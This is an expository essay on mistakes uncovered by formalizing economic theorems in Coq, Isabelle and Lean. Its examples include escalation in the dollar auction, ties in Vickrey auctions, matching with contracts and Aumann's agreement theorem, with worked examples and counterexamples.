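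The mistake does not affect Wiedijk's formal theorem, which assumes that both sets are finite. If he had removed the word "finite" from the declaration for the voters, no one could have completed the proof script. But Mizar checks only the script, and he made this claim in the accompanying article.

He was more cautious about another variation, in which voters could not submit ties but the social ranking could contain them. He thought the theorem would still hold, because a rule for ballots without ties can be extended to all ballots by first breaking each voter's ties in some fixed order. He wasn't entirely sure of this argument, so he formalized it. The argument was correct, though formalizing it took much more work than he had expected.

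Nipkow's article contains a similar slip. It says that a utility function can represent any ranking of a finite set, and that the same is true of any set no larger than the set of real numbers. A standard counterexample to the second claim is the set of pairs of real numbers, ranked by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. This set is the same size as the set of real numbers. If a utility function u represented the ranking, then for each real number x there would be a fraction between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1), because (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0). The intervals for different values of x do not overlap, so each real number would have a different fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions. The second claim is true of sets whose members can be listed one after another, such as the integers. Nipkow's formal proofs do not depend on this claim,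 because they use utility functions only for finite sets.

### Escalation in the dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which the loser pays too. Lescanne and Perrinel (2010), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, used Coq to analyse a version with two bidders. Alice and Bob take turns, starting with Alice, either adding a dollar to their own bid or stopping. When one stops, the other gets a prize worth v dollars, and both pay what they have bid. If Alice stops at once, Bob gets the prize for nothing.

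In experiments, people often raise their bids very high in this auction, and several game theorists have called such escalation irrational or paradoxical. Lescanne and Perrinel argue that those theorists analysed a finite version of the game and wrongly applied the result to the infinite one.

The usual way to make the game finite is to limit the bidders' money. Suppose the prize is worth $3 and each bidder has $4. Backward induction then goes as follows:

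1. If both have bid $4, Alice cannot bid again. She loses $4, and Bob gets the prize and loses $1 overall.
2. One move earlier, Alice has bid $4 and Bob $3. Bob loses $3 if he stops and $1 if he bids, so he bids.
3. Before that, both have bid $3. Alice loses $3 if she stops. If she bids, Bob will bid too and she will lose $4, so she stops.
4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn. Bob would always bid and Alice would always stop, so Alice never starts.

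Now suppose that Bob has only $3. When Alice has bid $4 and Bob $3, Bob cannot continue. By backward induction, Alice always bids and Bob always stops, so Alice wins the prize with her first dollar. Each case has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, which depends on who runs out of money first.

If money is unlimited there is no last bid, and backward induction has nowhere to start. Lescanne and Perrinel use coinduction, a method for reasoning about infinite objects. They define a strategy profile as subgame perfect if it meets three conditions:

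- Play eventually ends, whatever position it starts from.
- The player who is about to move picks an option at least as good as the other.
- The profile is also subgame perfect from each of the two positions that could come next.

In a finite game, applying the third condition repeatedly eventually leads to positions where the game is over. In an infinite game, it can be applied forever, and the definition is read coinductively, which means a profile qualifies unless one of the conditions fails somewhere. A proof that a profile qualifies assumes that it qualifies from the next round onward and shows that it qualifies from the current round. Coq accepts this seemingly circular argument as long as the proof applies the assumption only to a later part of the game.

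Suppose that v is greater than 1. The profile in which Alice always stops and Bob always bids is then subgame perfect. At Alice's turn, both have bid some amount n. If she stops, she loses n. If she bids, Bob will bid too, and she will stop at her next turn and lose n + 1. At Bob's turn, he has bid n and Alice n + 1. If he stops, he loses n. If he bids, Alice will stop and his payoff will be v − (n + 1), which is better than −n. These comparisons hold for every n. The profile in which Alice always bids and Bob always stops is also subgame perfect, so the infinite game has at least two equilibria, although each of the finite games has only one.

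Theorists often discount later payoffs in infinite games, so that distant moves hardly matter and they can verify a subgame perfect equilibrium by checking one change of move at a time. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (Abramsky and Winschel, 2012) characterizes all the subgame perfect equilibria of the dollar auction without discounting. Lescanne and Perrinel do not discount payoffs either, but they consider only players who change finitely many of their choices.

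Lescanne and Perrinel themselves had mistakenly believed that it was a Nash equilibrium for both players to stop at every turn, until they failed to prove it in Coq. They then proved that it is not an equilibrium if v is greater than 1, because Alice can bid a dollar and take the prize if Bob always stops.

They say they were misled by the finite game, whose only equilibrium, they claim, is for both players to stop at every turn. With their payoffs this is wrong, because Alice's winning bid is just as good in a finite game, provided she has a dollar to bid. Their Coq proofs cover the infinite game, so they did not check this claim about the finite one. *Intelligent escalation and the principle of relativity* (2015) says only that the equilibrium of the finite game is not to start, which is true if both bidders have $4 but not if Bob has $3.

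The accusation also doesn't seem to fit Shubik. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, quotes him as saying that he analyzes only the game without a fixed end, because an upper limit on bids adds little of interest.

In both equilibria, one player stops at the first opportunity, so neither involves escalation. Lescanne and Perrinel get escalation by combining them. At any turn, Alice may expect Bob to stop from then on, and bidding is then her part of an equilibrium. Bob may expect the same of Alice. If both keep thinking this way, the bidding never ends. Lescanne and Perrinel conclude that escalation is rational.

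This conclusion depends on what "rational" means. Lescanne and Perrinel count a move as rational if it belongs to some subgame perfect equilibrium, and they acknowledge that not everyone agrees. But in an equilibrium the players are normally right about each other's strategies, whereas here both are wrong at every turn. Endless bidding is also not subgame perfect by their own definition, because play never ends. It counts as a Nash equilibrium by their definition only because that definition compares payoffs, and endless play has none. *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using coinduction* (2009) relies on the same technicality to prove that "never give up" is a Nash equilibrium.

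Game theorists already knew of equilibria like these. The dollar auction closely resembles the war of attrition, a model from the 1970s in which two contestants lose more the longer they stay, and the last to leave wins. In some of its equilibria, one contestant leaves at once because the other never will. In another, both leave at random times.

The dollar auction also has an equilibrium in which the players randomize. Suppose the prize is worth v dollars and each player stops with probability 1/v at each turn. Bidding another dollar then gives a player a 1/v chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth exactly the dollar it costs, so the player is indifferent between bidding and stopping. If the prize is worth $3, each player stops a third of the time, and the chance that both bid at least $3 is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. Bidding can therefore exceed the value of the prize even though neither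 player is wrong about the other's strategy. This is a better argument that escalation can be rational than the one Lescanne and Perrinel give. Their formalization excludes this equilibrium because their strategy profiles specify a definite choice at every turn.

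## Ties, zeros and other boundary cases in auctions and market models

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid for a single item. One of the highest bidders wins and pays the highest of the other bids, and the losers pay nothing. In 1961 William Vickrey proved that bidding one's true value is weakly dominant, meaning that no different bid would leave the bidder better off, whatever the others bid. If everyone bids truthfully, the item also goes to someone who values it most.

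### Vickrey's theorem by cases

Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. Her payoff is $10 minus the price if she wins and $0 if she loses. The table shows what she gets from three bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $6 | She bids $10 | She bids $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $10 | 0 | 0, whoever wins the tie | 0 |
| $12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins. A truthful bid wins against a bid of $7, when she wants to win, and loses against $12, when she wants to lose. Against $10, winning or losing makes no difference to her, because if she wins she pays exactly what the item is worth to her.

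The general proof compares a truthful bid with any other. Let v be her value and m the highest rival bid.

1. The truthful bid wins. Then v ≥ m, and her payoff is v − m, which is at least 0.
   - If the other bid also wins, she pays the same price and gets the same payoff.
   - If the other bid loses, she gets 0.
2. The truthful bid loses. Then v ≤ m, and her payoff is 0.
   - If the other bid wins, she gets v − m, which is at most 0.
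   - If the other bid also loses, she gets 0.

*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) uses this argument to formalize the theorem. The formalization started from a version that the economist Eric Maskin published in 2004, which takes two sentences to state and six to prove. According to *ForMaRE* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2013), Maskin's text was not detailed enough to enter into a proof assistant, and following its structure would have added many unnecessary cases. The first expansion of his text had nine cases. The final Isabelle version has 404 lines, including supporting files.

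Maskin argues that if a bidder bids less than her value, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid lies strictly between her bid and her value. In that case she misses an item worth more to her than its price. He covers bids above her value "by symmetric argument". Kerber and colleagues object that he asserts, without proof, that this is the only case in which the outcome changes. The assertion is false when there are ties. If the bidder in the table bids $7 against a rival bid of $7, she may lose an item that she would have won by bidding $10, yet 7 is not strictly between 7 and 10. Losing the item leaves her worse off here too, so the theorem still holds and the proof is only missing a case. The four-case proof avoids this gap because its cases depend on who wins, not on how the bids compare.

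### What the formal version has to settle

The Isabelle theorem has two conditions that Maskin's does not mention: there is more than one bidder, and no valuation is negative.

With a single bidder, "the highest of the other bids" is the maximum of an empty set, a case that Lange and colleagues say the standard literature largely overlooks. They could either set this maximum to 0, so that a lone bidder gets the item for free, or require at least two bidders. The theorem holds for a lone bidder under any fixed price, since she wins and pays the same whatever she bids. But many textbooks call a bid weakly dominant only if it also does strictly better than each alternative against some rival bids, a requirement the formal definition omits. A truthful bid meets this requirement except when there is only one bidder.

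When several bidders tie for the highest bid, the formal definition requires that exactly one of them wins but doesn't specify which. The same bids can therefore lead to different outcomes, so the Isabelle version treats an auction as a relation between bids and outcomes rather than a function. Its definition of weak dominance compares every outcome that a truthful bid allows with every outcome that another bid allows, so the theorem holds however the auctioneer breaks ties.

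Whether truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction depends on how "second-highest bid" is defined when bids tie. If the bids are $10, $10 and $7, the winner should pay $10. Suppose the auctioneer instead charges the second-highest distinct amount, $7. A bidder who values the item at $12 and faces bids of $10 and $7 would gain $2 by bidding truthfully. If she bids $10, she ties for first place and gains $5 if she wins. With a coin toss to break the tie, she gains $2.50 on average, so truthful bidding is no longer dominant. A formalizer could easily make this mistake, because a set contains each number only once, and the set of bids would be {10, 7}. Lange and colleagues avoid it by removing the winning bidder, not the winning amount, before they take the maximum of the remaining bids.

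They also require bids and valuations to be at least 0. The four-case proof doesn't need this, since it only compares v with m. But if the auction forbids negative bids, someone who would pay $3 to avoid getting the item cannot bid truthfully, so the theorem has to exclude negative valuations as well. Without either restriction, if the bids were −$3 and −$5, the seller would pay the winner $5. Second-price auctions for contracts work this way, since the contractor who offers the lowest price gets the job and is paid the second-lowest price.

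Exhaustive search can also handle ties. Kerber and colleagues describe a check of Vickrey's theorem by Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, who used a model checker, a program that inspects every state of a finite system. They reduced the infinite range of possible bids to three values, representing bids above, equal to and below the bidder's valuation. The check took a quarter of a second and covered any number of bidders, but they had to prove by hand that three values are enough.

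None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, say that auction theory has no well-known errors in theorems derived by hand. The mistakes by prominent economists that Kerber and colleagues cite come from other fields, and human readers found most of them:

- John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conjectured that stable sets, their proposed solutions to cooperative games, always exist. Counterexamples took almost a quarter-century to appear.
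- Hatfield and Milgrom's 2005 paper on matching markets relied on a hidden assumption, which Aygün and Sönmez pointed out in 2013.
- In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published four axioms meant to characterize a rule for choice under uncertainty. Arlegi showed in 2003 that the rule violates one of them. Geist and Endriss later found by computer search that the axioms contradict one another.

### Auctions of several items

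In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, such as a group of radio licences. Caminati and colleagues formalized Vickrey's auction for this setting. Each bidder names an amount for every bundle, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids. Bidder n then pays

p = α − β,

where α is the highest total that the other bidders could reach if n were absent, and β is the total of their bids for the bundles they actually receive. In other words, n pays for what the others lose by n's presence. With a single item, this is the second-price rule. It also settles the case of a lone bidder, who pays nothing because α and β are both 0.

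Caminati and colleagues give an example with two items, A and B. Bidder 1 bids $2 for the pair. Bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 for either item alone, and all other bids are 0. The highest total is $4, reached by giving bidders 2 and 3 one item each. Without bidder 2, the highest total would be $2. Bidder 2 pays that total minus bidder 3's winning bid, which is $2 − $2 = $0. Bidder 3 also pays $0 by the same calculation, so the seller receives nothing for the two items.

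The example also contains a tie, because either winner could get A. To break ties, the auctioneer draws a random number for every combination of a bidder and a bundle, including the empty bundle. The tied allocation with the highest sum of these numbers wins. Including the empty bundle keeps the rule neutral, because otherwise the sum would have two random numbers for an allocation with two winners but only one for an allocation with a single winner.

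Two of the random sums could still be equal. This has probability zero if the numbers come from a continuous range, but a computer's random numbers have limited precision. The proof that the outcome is unique assumes that the tie-breaking rule is a function and so always picks a single allocation, which the random sums alone do not guarantee.

Caminati and colleagues specify how the goods are divided by splitting them into bundles and then matching bundles with bidders. Each bidder gets at most one bundle, and some bundles may stay unsold. Each bundle goes to at most one bidder, so no item can be sold twice.

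The paper's textbook-style formula for the same thing has a slip. It requires that n ≠ n′ if and only if the bundles of bidders n and n′ have no items in common. When n and n′ are the same bidder, that bidder's bundle must therefore have an item in common with itself, which an empty bundle does not. Read literally, the formula requires every bidder to get something, which rules out the paper's own example, where bidder 1 gets nothing. The formula should require only that different bidders have bundles with no items in common. The Isabelle definition avoids the problem because it gives a losing bidder no bundle, rather than an empty one.

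The auction is soundly specified if three claims hold:

1. Every admissible set of bids leads to an outcome.
2. No outcome allocates an item twice, allocates an item that is not for sale, or includes a negative payment.
3. No set of bids leads to two different outcomes.

The first claim holds because there are finitely many allocations, so at least one has the highest total. Payments are never negative because the others could keep their bundles if bidder n were absent, so α is at least β. The third claim depends on the tie-breaking rule.

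Isabelle cannot turn a definition like "an allocation with the highest total" into a program, so Caminati and colleagues wrote a second definition as an algorithm. In 2013 they were still proving that the two definitions agree. Kerber and colleagues report that a 2015 paper by the same team includes the proof. Soundness does not imply that bidders should be truthful. Garg's library contains a proof that they should be in finite combinatorial auctions, as part of its formalization of a 2002 paper by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham.

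### Corrections in Garg's library

Garg's library also records corrections to several papers on markets and platforms. These corrections appear in notes and machine-written reports from July 2026, when people had reviewed few of the underlying formal statements.

The claim about a strict fall in variance comes from a paper on rating systems by Ma, Bernstein, Johari and Garg. Suppose that each of a product's t reviews is positive with probability q, the product's quality. To keep early ratings from swinging widely, the platform averages in k imaginary reviews, some positive and some negative. The variance of the resulting rating is

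t·q(1 − q) / (k + t)².

A larger k makes the denominator larger, which lowers the variance when 0 < q < 1. With 10 real reviews and q = 0.5, the variance falls from 0.025 to 0.00625 as k goes from 0 to 10. But if q is 0 or 1, as when every buyer likes the product, the numerator is 0 and the variance is 0 for every k. The claim can be repaired by assuming 0 < q < 1, or by saying only that the variance never rises, which Lean confirms without the extra condition. Garg records this as an additional assumption and not as an incorrect statement, but the paper's conditions allow q to be 0 or 1, so the strict claim is false as stated.

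The bound in Proposition 2 of the recommender-system paper seems to be missing a factor of 2. Garg's note gives no value at which the printed bound fails. Such a slip can go unnoticed. Suppose an error is at most 2/n but a paper prints 1/n. At n = 100, the true error could be 0.015, which is above the printed bound of 0.01. But both bounds shrink to zero as n grows, so a proof about the limit works with either.

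In a 2004 paper on fair division by Lipton, Markakis, Mossel and Saberi, the proof of Lemma 2.4 cuts an interval into finitely many pieces, none worth more than α to any player. It works from left to right, choosing an endpoint x such that the piece from 0 to x is worth at most α to everyone. As written, the proof appears to take the smallest such x, which would normally be 0. The first piece would then have no length, and the procedure would never advance.

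The proof needs the largest x instead. Suppose α is 1/4, one player values the interval evenly, and another values only the left half, also evenly. The largest x is 1/8, where the second player's value reaches 1/4. Repeating this step gives cuts at 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2 and 3/4. The procedure must stop because every piece except perhaps the last uses up 1/4 of some player's total value.

Even "largest" can fail if single points have value. Suppose a player assigns 0.2 to the point 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly. Every piece that ends before 0.1 is worth less than 0.08, but including that point raises the value to 0.28. Every x below 0.1 is acceptable but 0.1 is not, so there is no largest acceptable x. The cut has to go at the supremum, 0.1, with the point itself left for the next piece. The correction in Garg's report is therefore a "maximal/supremal" endpoint. The report lists the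 slip as a typo because the lemma does not change.

Human authors corrected an upper bound on auction revenue. Goldberg, Hartline and Wright's 2001 conference paper, which is about goods such as software that a seller can copy freely, states the bound without restriction in Theorem 8.2. The 2006 journal version introduces a class of "monotone" auctions and proves the bound for truthful randomized auctions in that class. Garg's library uses the journal wording.

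A common benchmark for such auctions is the most that a seller could earn by charging everyone the same price, but some truthful auctions earn more. Suppose a seller offers Ann a copy for $9 and Bob a copy for $4, whatever they bid, so neither can gain by lying. If Ann values a copy at $10 and Bob values one at $5, the seller earns $13. The best single price earns $10, either from Ann alone at $10 or from both at $5. A monotonicity condition can exclude auctions like this one, which offer the higher bidder a worse price.

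### True except on a set of probability zero

A number drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1 can be exactly 0.5, but the probability of this is zero. The claim that the number is not 0.5 is therefore true "up to measure 0", meaning except on a set of probability zero. Economists who model large populations with continuous distributions often prove claims of this kind, sometimes without stating the exception.

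For example, suppose a driver receives offers of trips whose lengths follow a continuous distribution, and she makes money on every trip. If she maximizes her expected earnings, she accepts all trips except perhaps some whose total probability is zero. She does not necessarily accept every trip. An offer of exactly 10 minutes has probability zero, so refusing such trips would not change her expected earnings.

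Garg reports that the AI agent writing his Lean proofs stalled several times because it was trying to prove a claim at every point, although the paper had proved it only up to measure 0. The stronger claim may be false, or it may be true but not follow from the paper's argument, because an argument about averages doesn't establish what happens at any single point. The agent's instructions now suggest the weaker reading as the default for papers that rely heavily on probability. Even the weaker claim can take a lot of work to formalize. Two papers, on test-optional admissions and on surge pricing for drivers, took well over 100,000 lines each, many of them for claims such as that a strategy is optimal up to measure 0.

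The agent also spent effort on boundary cases that could not arise. For the surge-pricing paper, it wrote long proofs because it missed that the paper's assumptions already ruled out a zero denominator.

If bidders' values are independent and follow a continuous distribution, truthful bids tie with probability zero, so ties don't affect a theorem about average revenue. But real bids come in whole dollars or cents. Even financial exchanges that allow prices in fractions of a penny have a smallest unit, as Lange and colleagues note. If two bidders each pick a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of tying. Vickrey's theorem has to cover ties even when they have probability zero, because it applies to every possible rival bid.

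## Definitions that omit a condition the proof uses

Sometimes an author defines a term broadly while picturing a narrower class of things, and the proof then uses a property that only the narrower class has. The proof covers the cases the author had in mind but not all the cases the definition allows. Readers who picture the same narrower class will not notice the gap.

### Matching with contracts

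In 2005 John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom published a model of hiring that also covers some auctions. Doctors and hospitals sign contracts. Each contract names one doctor, one hospital and terms such as a salary. Every doctor ranks the contracts that name them and signs at most one. Every hospital has a choice function C, where C(S) is the set of contracts it would sign if S were the set available, with at most one contract per doctor.

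An outcome is a set of contracts in which no doctor appears twice. It is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Nobody wants to cancel. Every doctor prefers their contract to having no job, and every hospital, if offered only the contracts it has, chooses all of them.
- Nobody wants to renegotiate. That would take a hospital and a new set of contracts, Z, such that the hospital would choose exactly Z from Z and its present contracts combined, and every doctor in Z either prefers the new contract or already has it.

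Hatfield and Milgrom's existence theorem assumes that hospitals treat contracts as substitutes, meaning that a hospital that rejects a contract from one set still rejects it when more contracts are added to the set. A hospital that hires a surgeon only if it can also get an anaesthetist violates this condition. According to the theorem, a stable outcome exists if every hospital meets the condition.

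One way to prove this is to describe a procedure that finds a stable outcome. Every doctor offers their favourite contract to the hospital it names. Each hospital applies C to all the offers it has received so far, holds the ones it chooses and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors then offer their next favourite, and so on until nobody has an offer left to make. Because contracts are substitutes, a hospital never later chooses a contract it has rejected, so no doctor ends up with two jobs.

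Let O be the set of all offers a hospital has received, and let Y = C(O) be the contracts it ends up with. Suppose the hospital could renegotiate to some set of contracts Z. The doctors in Z like those contracts at least as much as what they have, so they have already offered them, and O contains everything in Y and Z. The hospital rejected the rest of O. If those rejected contracts were removed, it would still choose Y from Y ∪ Z, so it would not choose Z.

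The last sentence uses a condition that does not follow from the definitions. Under this condition, which economists call the irrelevance of rejected contracts, taking away a contract that a hospital rejects does not change what it chooses. In symbols, if x is not in C(S ∪ {x}), then C(S ∪ {x}) = C(S). A hospital that ranks all possible sets of contracts and picks the best one available always meets this condition, since the best set stays the best when other options disappear. But a choice function can be any rule for picking contracts, and some rules violate the condition.

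Suppose there is one hospital, and Ann, Ben and Cora each have one contract to offer and want the job. The hospital chooses as follows.

| Applicants | Hospital hires |
|---|---|
| Any one doctor | That doctor |
| Ann and Ben | Ben |
| Ben and Cora | Cora |
| Cora and Ann | Ann |
| All three | Nobody |

This rule meets the substitutes condition because each doctor loses to one of the others, and the hospital rejects all three when they all apply. It violates the irrelevance of rejected contracts because if Cora, who would have been rejected anyway, withdraws from the full set, the hospital hires Ben instead of nobody.

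No outcome is stable. If the hospital has hired nobody, it would take Ann. If it has hired Ann, it would replace her with Ben when he applies. It would likewise replace Ben with Cora, and Cora with Ann. It would not keep two or three doctors. The procedure ends with nobody hired, because all three apply at once and the hospital rejects them all.

Orhan Aygün and Tayfun Sönmez pointed out in 2013 that Hatfield and Milgrom had left it unclear whether a hospital starts with a ranking or with a choice function. The existence theorem is true as stated if the hospital starts with a ranking, but if it starts with a choice function, the theorem is false unless the irrelevance of rejected contracts is added as a condition. The choice-function reading matters in practice because many institutions have no ranking of every possible intake and instead choose applicants by a written procedure, which may,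 for example, reserve places for certain groups.

The repair is unnecessary if the hospital also satisfies the law of aggregate demand, a common condition that requires a hospital with more contracts available to sign at least as many as before. Suppose the hospital rejects x from S ∪ {x}. The substitutes condition implies that it also chooses from S everything it chose from S ∪ {x}. The law of aggregate demand implies that it chooses no more contracts from S than from S ∪ {x}, so the two choices are the same. The hospital in the example violates this law because it hires one applicant when two are available but none when three are.

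Gammie's 2016 Isabelle formalization of stable matching starts from choice functions, so he had to explicitly assume the irrelevance of rejected contracts in the theorems that need it. Isabelle would have left a goal open without that assumption, but human readers had already discovered the omission in 2013.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and then learn different things. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Economists use the theorem to study trade and information, and some arguments about AI alignment cite it. It relies on these definitions:

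- A state is a full description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states.
- A person's information partition divides the states into non-overlapping cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more.
- A common prior is a probability distribution p over the states that both people start from. A person's posterior for an event A is p(A ∩ cell) / p(cell), where the cell is the one they have learned.
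- An event is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

Aumann also gives a test for common knowledge. One starts at the true state, moves to any state that the first person cannot tell apart from it, then to any state that the second person cannot tell apart from that one, and so on. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable this way.

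Aumann's example has four equally likely states, numbered here from 1 to 4. The event A happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's posterior for A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob's posterior for A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the true state is 1, Ann knows that Bob's posterior is 1/3 and Bob knows that Ann's is 1/2, yet they disagree. This is consistent with the theorem because Bob's posterior is not common knowledge. He thinks the state could be 3, and in state 3 Ann could not rule out state 4, where his posterior is 1.

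For the proof, let P be the set of reachable states, and suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is q₁ and Bob's is q₂.

1. P consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. In each of them her posterior is q₁, so p(A ∩ cell) = q₁ · p(cell).
2. Adding up these equations gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P).
3. The same argument for Bob gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P).
4. Since p(P) is not zero, q₁ = q₂.

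In the example, P contains all four states and the prior probability of A is 1/2. Bob's posteriors average to 1/2, since 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. If his posterior were the same in both cells, it would have to be 1/2, like Ann's.

Ann and Bob can reach agreement by talking. If Bob announces 1/3, Ann can rule out state 4. In state 3 she would then know the state and change her posterior to 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3. That leaves him with states 1 and 2, and his posterior becomes 1/2.

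### What the Lean proof added

In 2026 Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang formalized the theorem in Lean in *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*. AxiomProver, an AI system built by the startup Axiom Math, wrote most of the formal text. The code, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains a version of the theorem that people tidied and AxiomProver's proof of a second version, which replaces common knowledge with a weaker condition.

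Aumann printed the proof above in 1976, and called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the framework. Press coverage wrongly described the theorem as unproven or the proof as broken. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, claims that the theorem was "never mathematically proven until Axiom tackled it with AI". Another copy of the article has the headline *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years*. Kominers made the more modest claim to Lichtenberg that the proof relied implicitly on more than people had realized.

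This is a fair comment on the theorem's one-sentence summary, which mentions only equal priors and common knowledge. But Aumann's formal set-up also assumes that information comes in partitions and that every combination of the two people's cells has positive probability. He also points out what he calls an implicit assumption, that the partitions themselves are common knowledge.

The paper's subtitle mentions "assumption accounting", which amounts to tracking what each step of a proof uses. A person can do much of that by hand for a proof this short.

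| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Information comes in partitions | P splits into cells that don't overlap | In a finite model, a person may fail to notice what they don't know |
| Every cell has positive probability | To define the posteriors and to divide by p(P) | P has positive probability, and its cells can be listed one after another |
| The priors are the same | To compare steps 2 and 3 | The two priors give A the same probability within P |
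| The posteriors are common knowledge | Each posterior is constant across P | For near-agreement, a high degree of shared confidence |

For the first row, suppose Ann has an alarm that rings in state 1 and stays silent in state 2. She knows the state is 1 when it rings, but she doesn't notice when it is silent, so in state 2 she considers both states possible. Her possible pieces of information, {1} and {1, 2}, overlap, so they do not form a partition. But if her posterior for A is q in both states, then p(A ∩ {1}) = q · p({1}) and p(A ∩ {1, 2}) = q · p({1, 2}). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives p(A ∩ {2}) = q · p({2}), so the addition in step 2 still works.

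In the second row, a cell with probability zero doesn't affect the equation, because it adds nothing to either side. But there can't be too many such cells. If a partition has a cell for every real number, all of them can have probability zero, and then every term in the sum is zero.

The third row came up in the comments on *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2026), the blog post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the Lean proof. Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from the formalization, since people had understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A reader replied that it reduces this assumption to a single equation, p₁(A | P) = p₂(A | P), where p₁ and p₂ are the two people's priors.

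The reader is right that assuming p₁(A | P) = p₂(A | P) is enough, but this is the same as assuming the conclusion. With separate priors, steps 2 and 3 show that q₁ = p₁(A | P) and q₂ = p₂(A | P), so the equation holds exactly when the posteriors are equal. A common prior is a stronger assumption, but one can argue for it without first knowing whether the two people agree about A.

AxiomProver's second proof deals with the fourth row and concerns p-belief. A person p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p, where p is a number such as 0.99, not the prior. An event is common p-belief if both people p-believe it, both p-believe that they both do, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that when p is close to 1, posteriors that are common p-belief must be close to each other.

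If Ann's and Bob's posteriors for A, q₁ and q₂, are common p-belief, there is an event C that includes the true state. Whenever C happens, both people give it at least probability p, and their posteriors for A are q₁ and q₂. Ann's posterior is q₁ in each of her cells that overlap C, so A has probability q₁ in the union of those cells, and C has probability at least p in that union. If A has probability x within C, then q₁ lies between px and px + (1 − p), because A might never happen or always happen in the rest of the union. The same argument gives the same bounds for q₂, so the two posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p, which is one percentage point when p = 0.99.

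### A shared prior that nobody knows is shared

Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, published in 2015, had already drawn up a list of assumptions without a proof assistant. He names four that the proof uses and the one-sentence theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge:

1. which prior the two people share;
2. that both update it by conditionalization, which is the formula for posteriors above;
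3. that anyone who knows something knows that they know it;
4. that both update only on truths.

The usual arguments for a common prior do not support the first assumption. Aumann adopted the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If so, two rational people share a prior, but Lederman observes that it does not follow that they know what it is, let alone that this is common knowledge. He likewise observes that the usual arguments for the other three assumptions support them in the actual state but not in every state that someone considers possible.

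This difference makes the one-sentence theorem false. The counterexample again has four states, with A happening in states 1 and 4, and two possible priors.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Second prior | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and always has the first prior. Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. He has the first prior in states 1 and 3, and the second in states 2 and 4. Ann's posterior for A is 1/2 in both of her cells, and Bob's is 2/3 in both of his, so the posteriors are common knowledge. In state 1, Ann and Bob have the same prior but still disagree. Ann doesn't know that they share a prior, because she can't rule out state 2.

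The theorem should state an assumption about how much rational people know about rationality and about each other. Even if reason alone determines the right prior, and rational people can work out what it is, each must also know that the other has worked it out, and so on. Aumann's defence of common knowledge of the partitions doesn't remove the need for this assumption. He argued that a full description of a state includes how each person gets information, so assuming the partitions are known loses no generality. The states in this example already specify Bob's prior, and the disagreement remains.

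Lederman cares about these assumptions because some economists use the theorem to argue that rational people need not share a prior. They point to scientists who have debated a question for decades, know one another's opinions and still disagree. According to Lederman, such disagreement may show only that one of the four further assumptions fails. He sets aside the possibilities that the scientists are irrational or that their opinions are not really common knowledge. The second possibility seems hard to set aside in practice, since common knowledge requires infinitely many conditions and nobody checks more than the first few.

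He also restricts his examples to finitely many states, so they don't depend on oddities of infinity. This restriction matters for the alarm example too. Lederman notes that Samet found counterexamples with infinitely many states, in which a person's possible knowledge becomes more precise without end.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum found a flaw in the proof of a related theorem. Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach had independently extended Aumann's result from probabilities to decisions. Their theorem is that like-minded people make the same decision if their decisions are common knowledge among them. The proof uses the decision a person would make if they knew only that the true state was in P. In the model, a person normally knows more, because they learn which of their own cells they are in, so the proof depends on decisions in a situation that the model may not include. *Agreeing on Decisions*,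 by Aumann and Hart, gives a formulation that avoids the problem. Aumann's original theorem does not have this problem, because p(A | P) is defined whether or not anyone could have exactly that information.

### One notion with several definitions

In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) used Lean to check results about Split Cycle, a voting method that Holliday and Pacuit had proposed in an earlier paper. Formalizing the results exposed definitions in a draft of that paper that left out conditions the proofs needed, such as that a set is not empty, and the authors corrected them.

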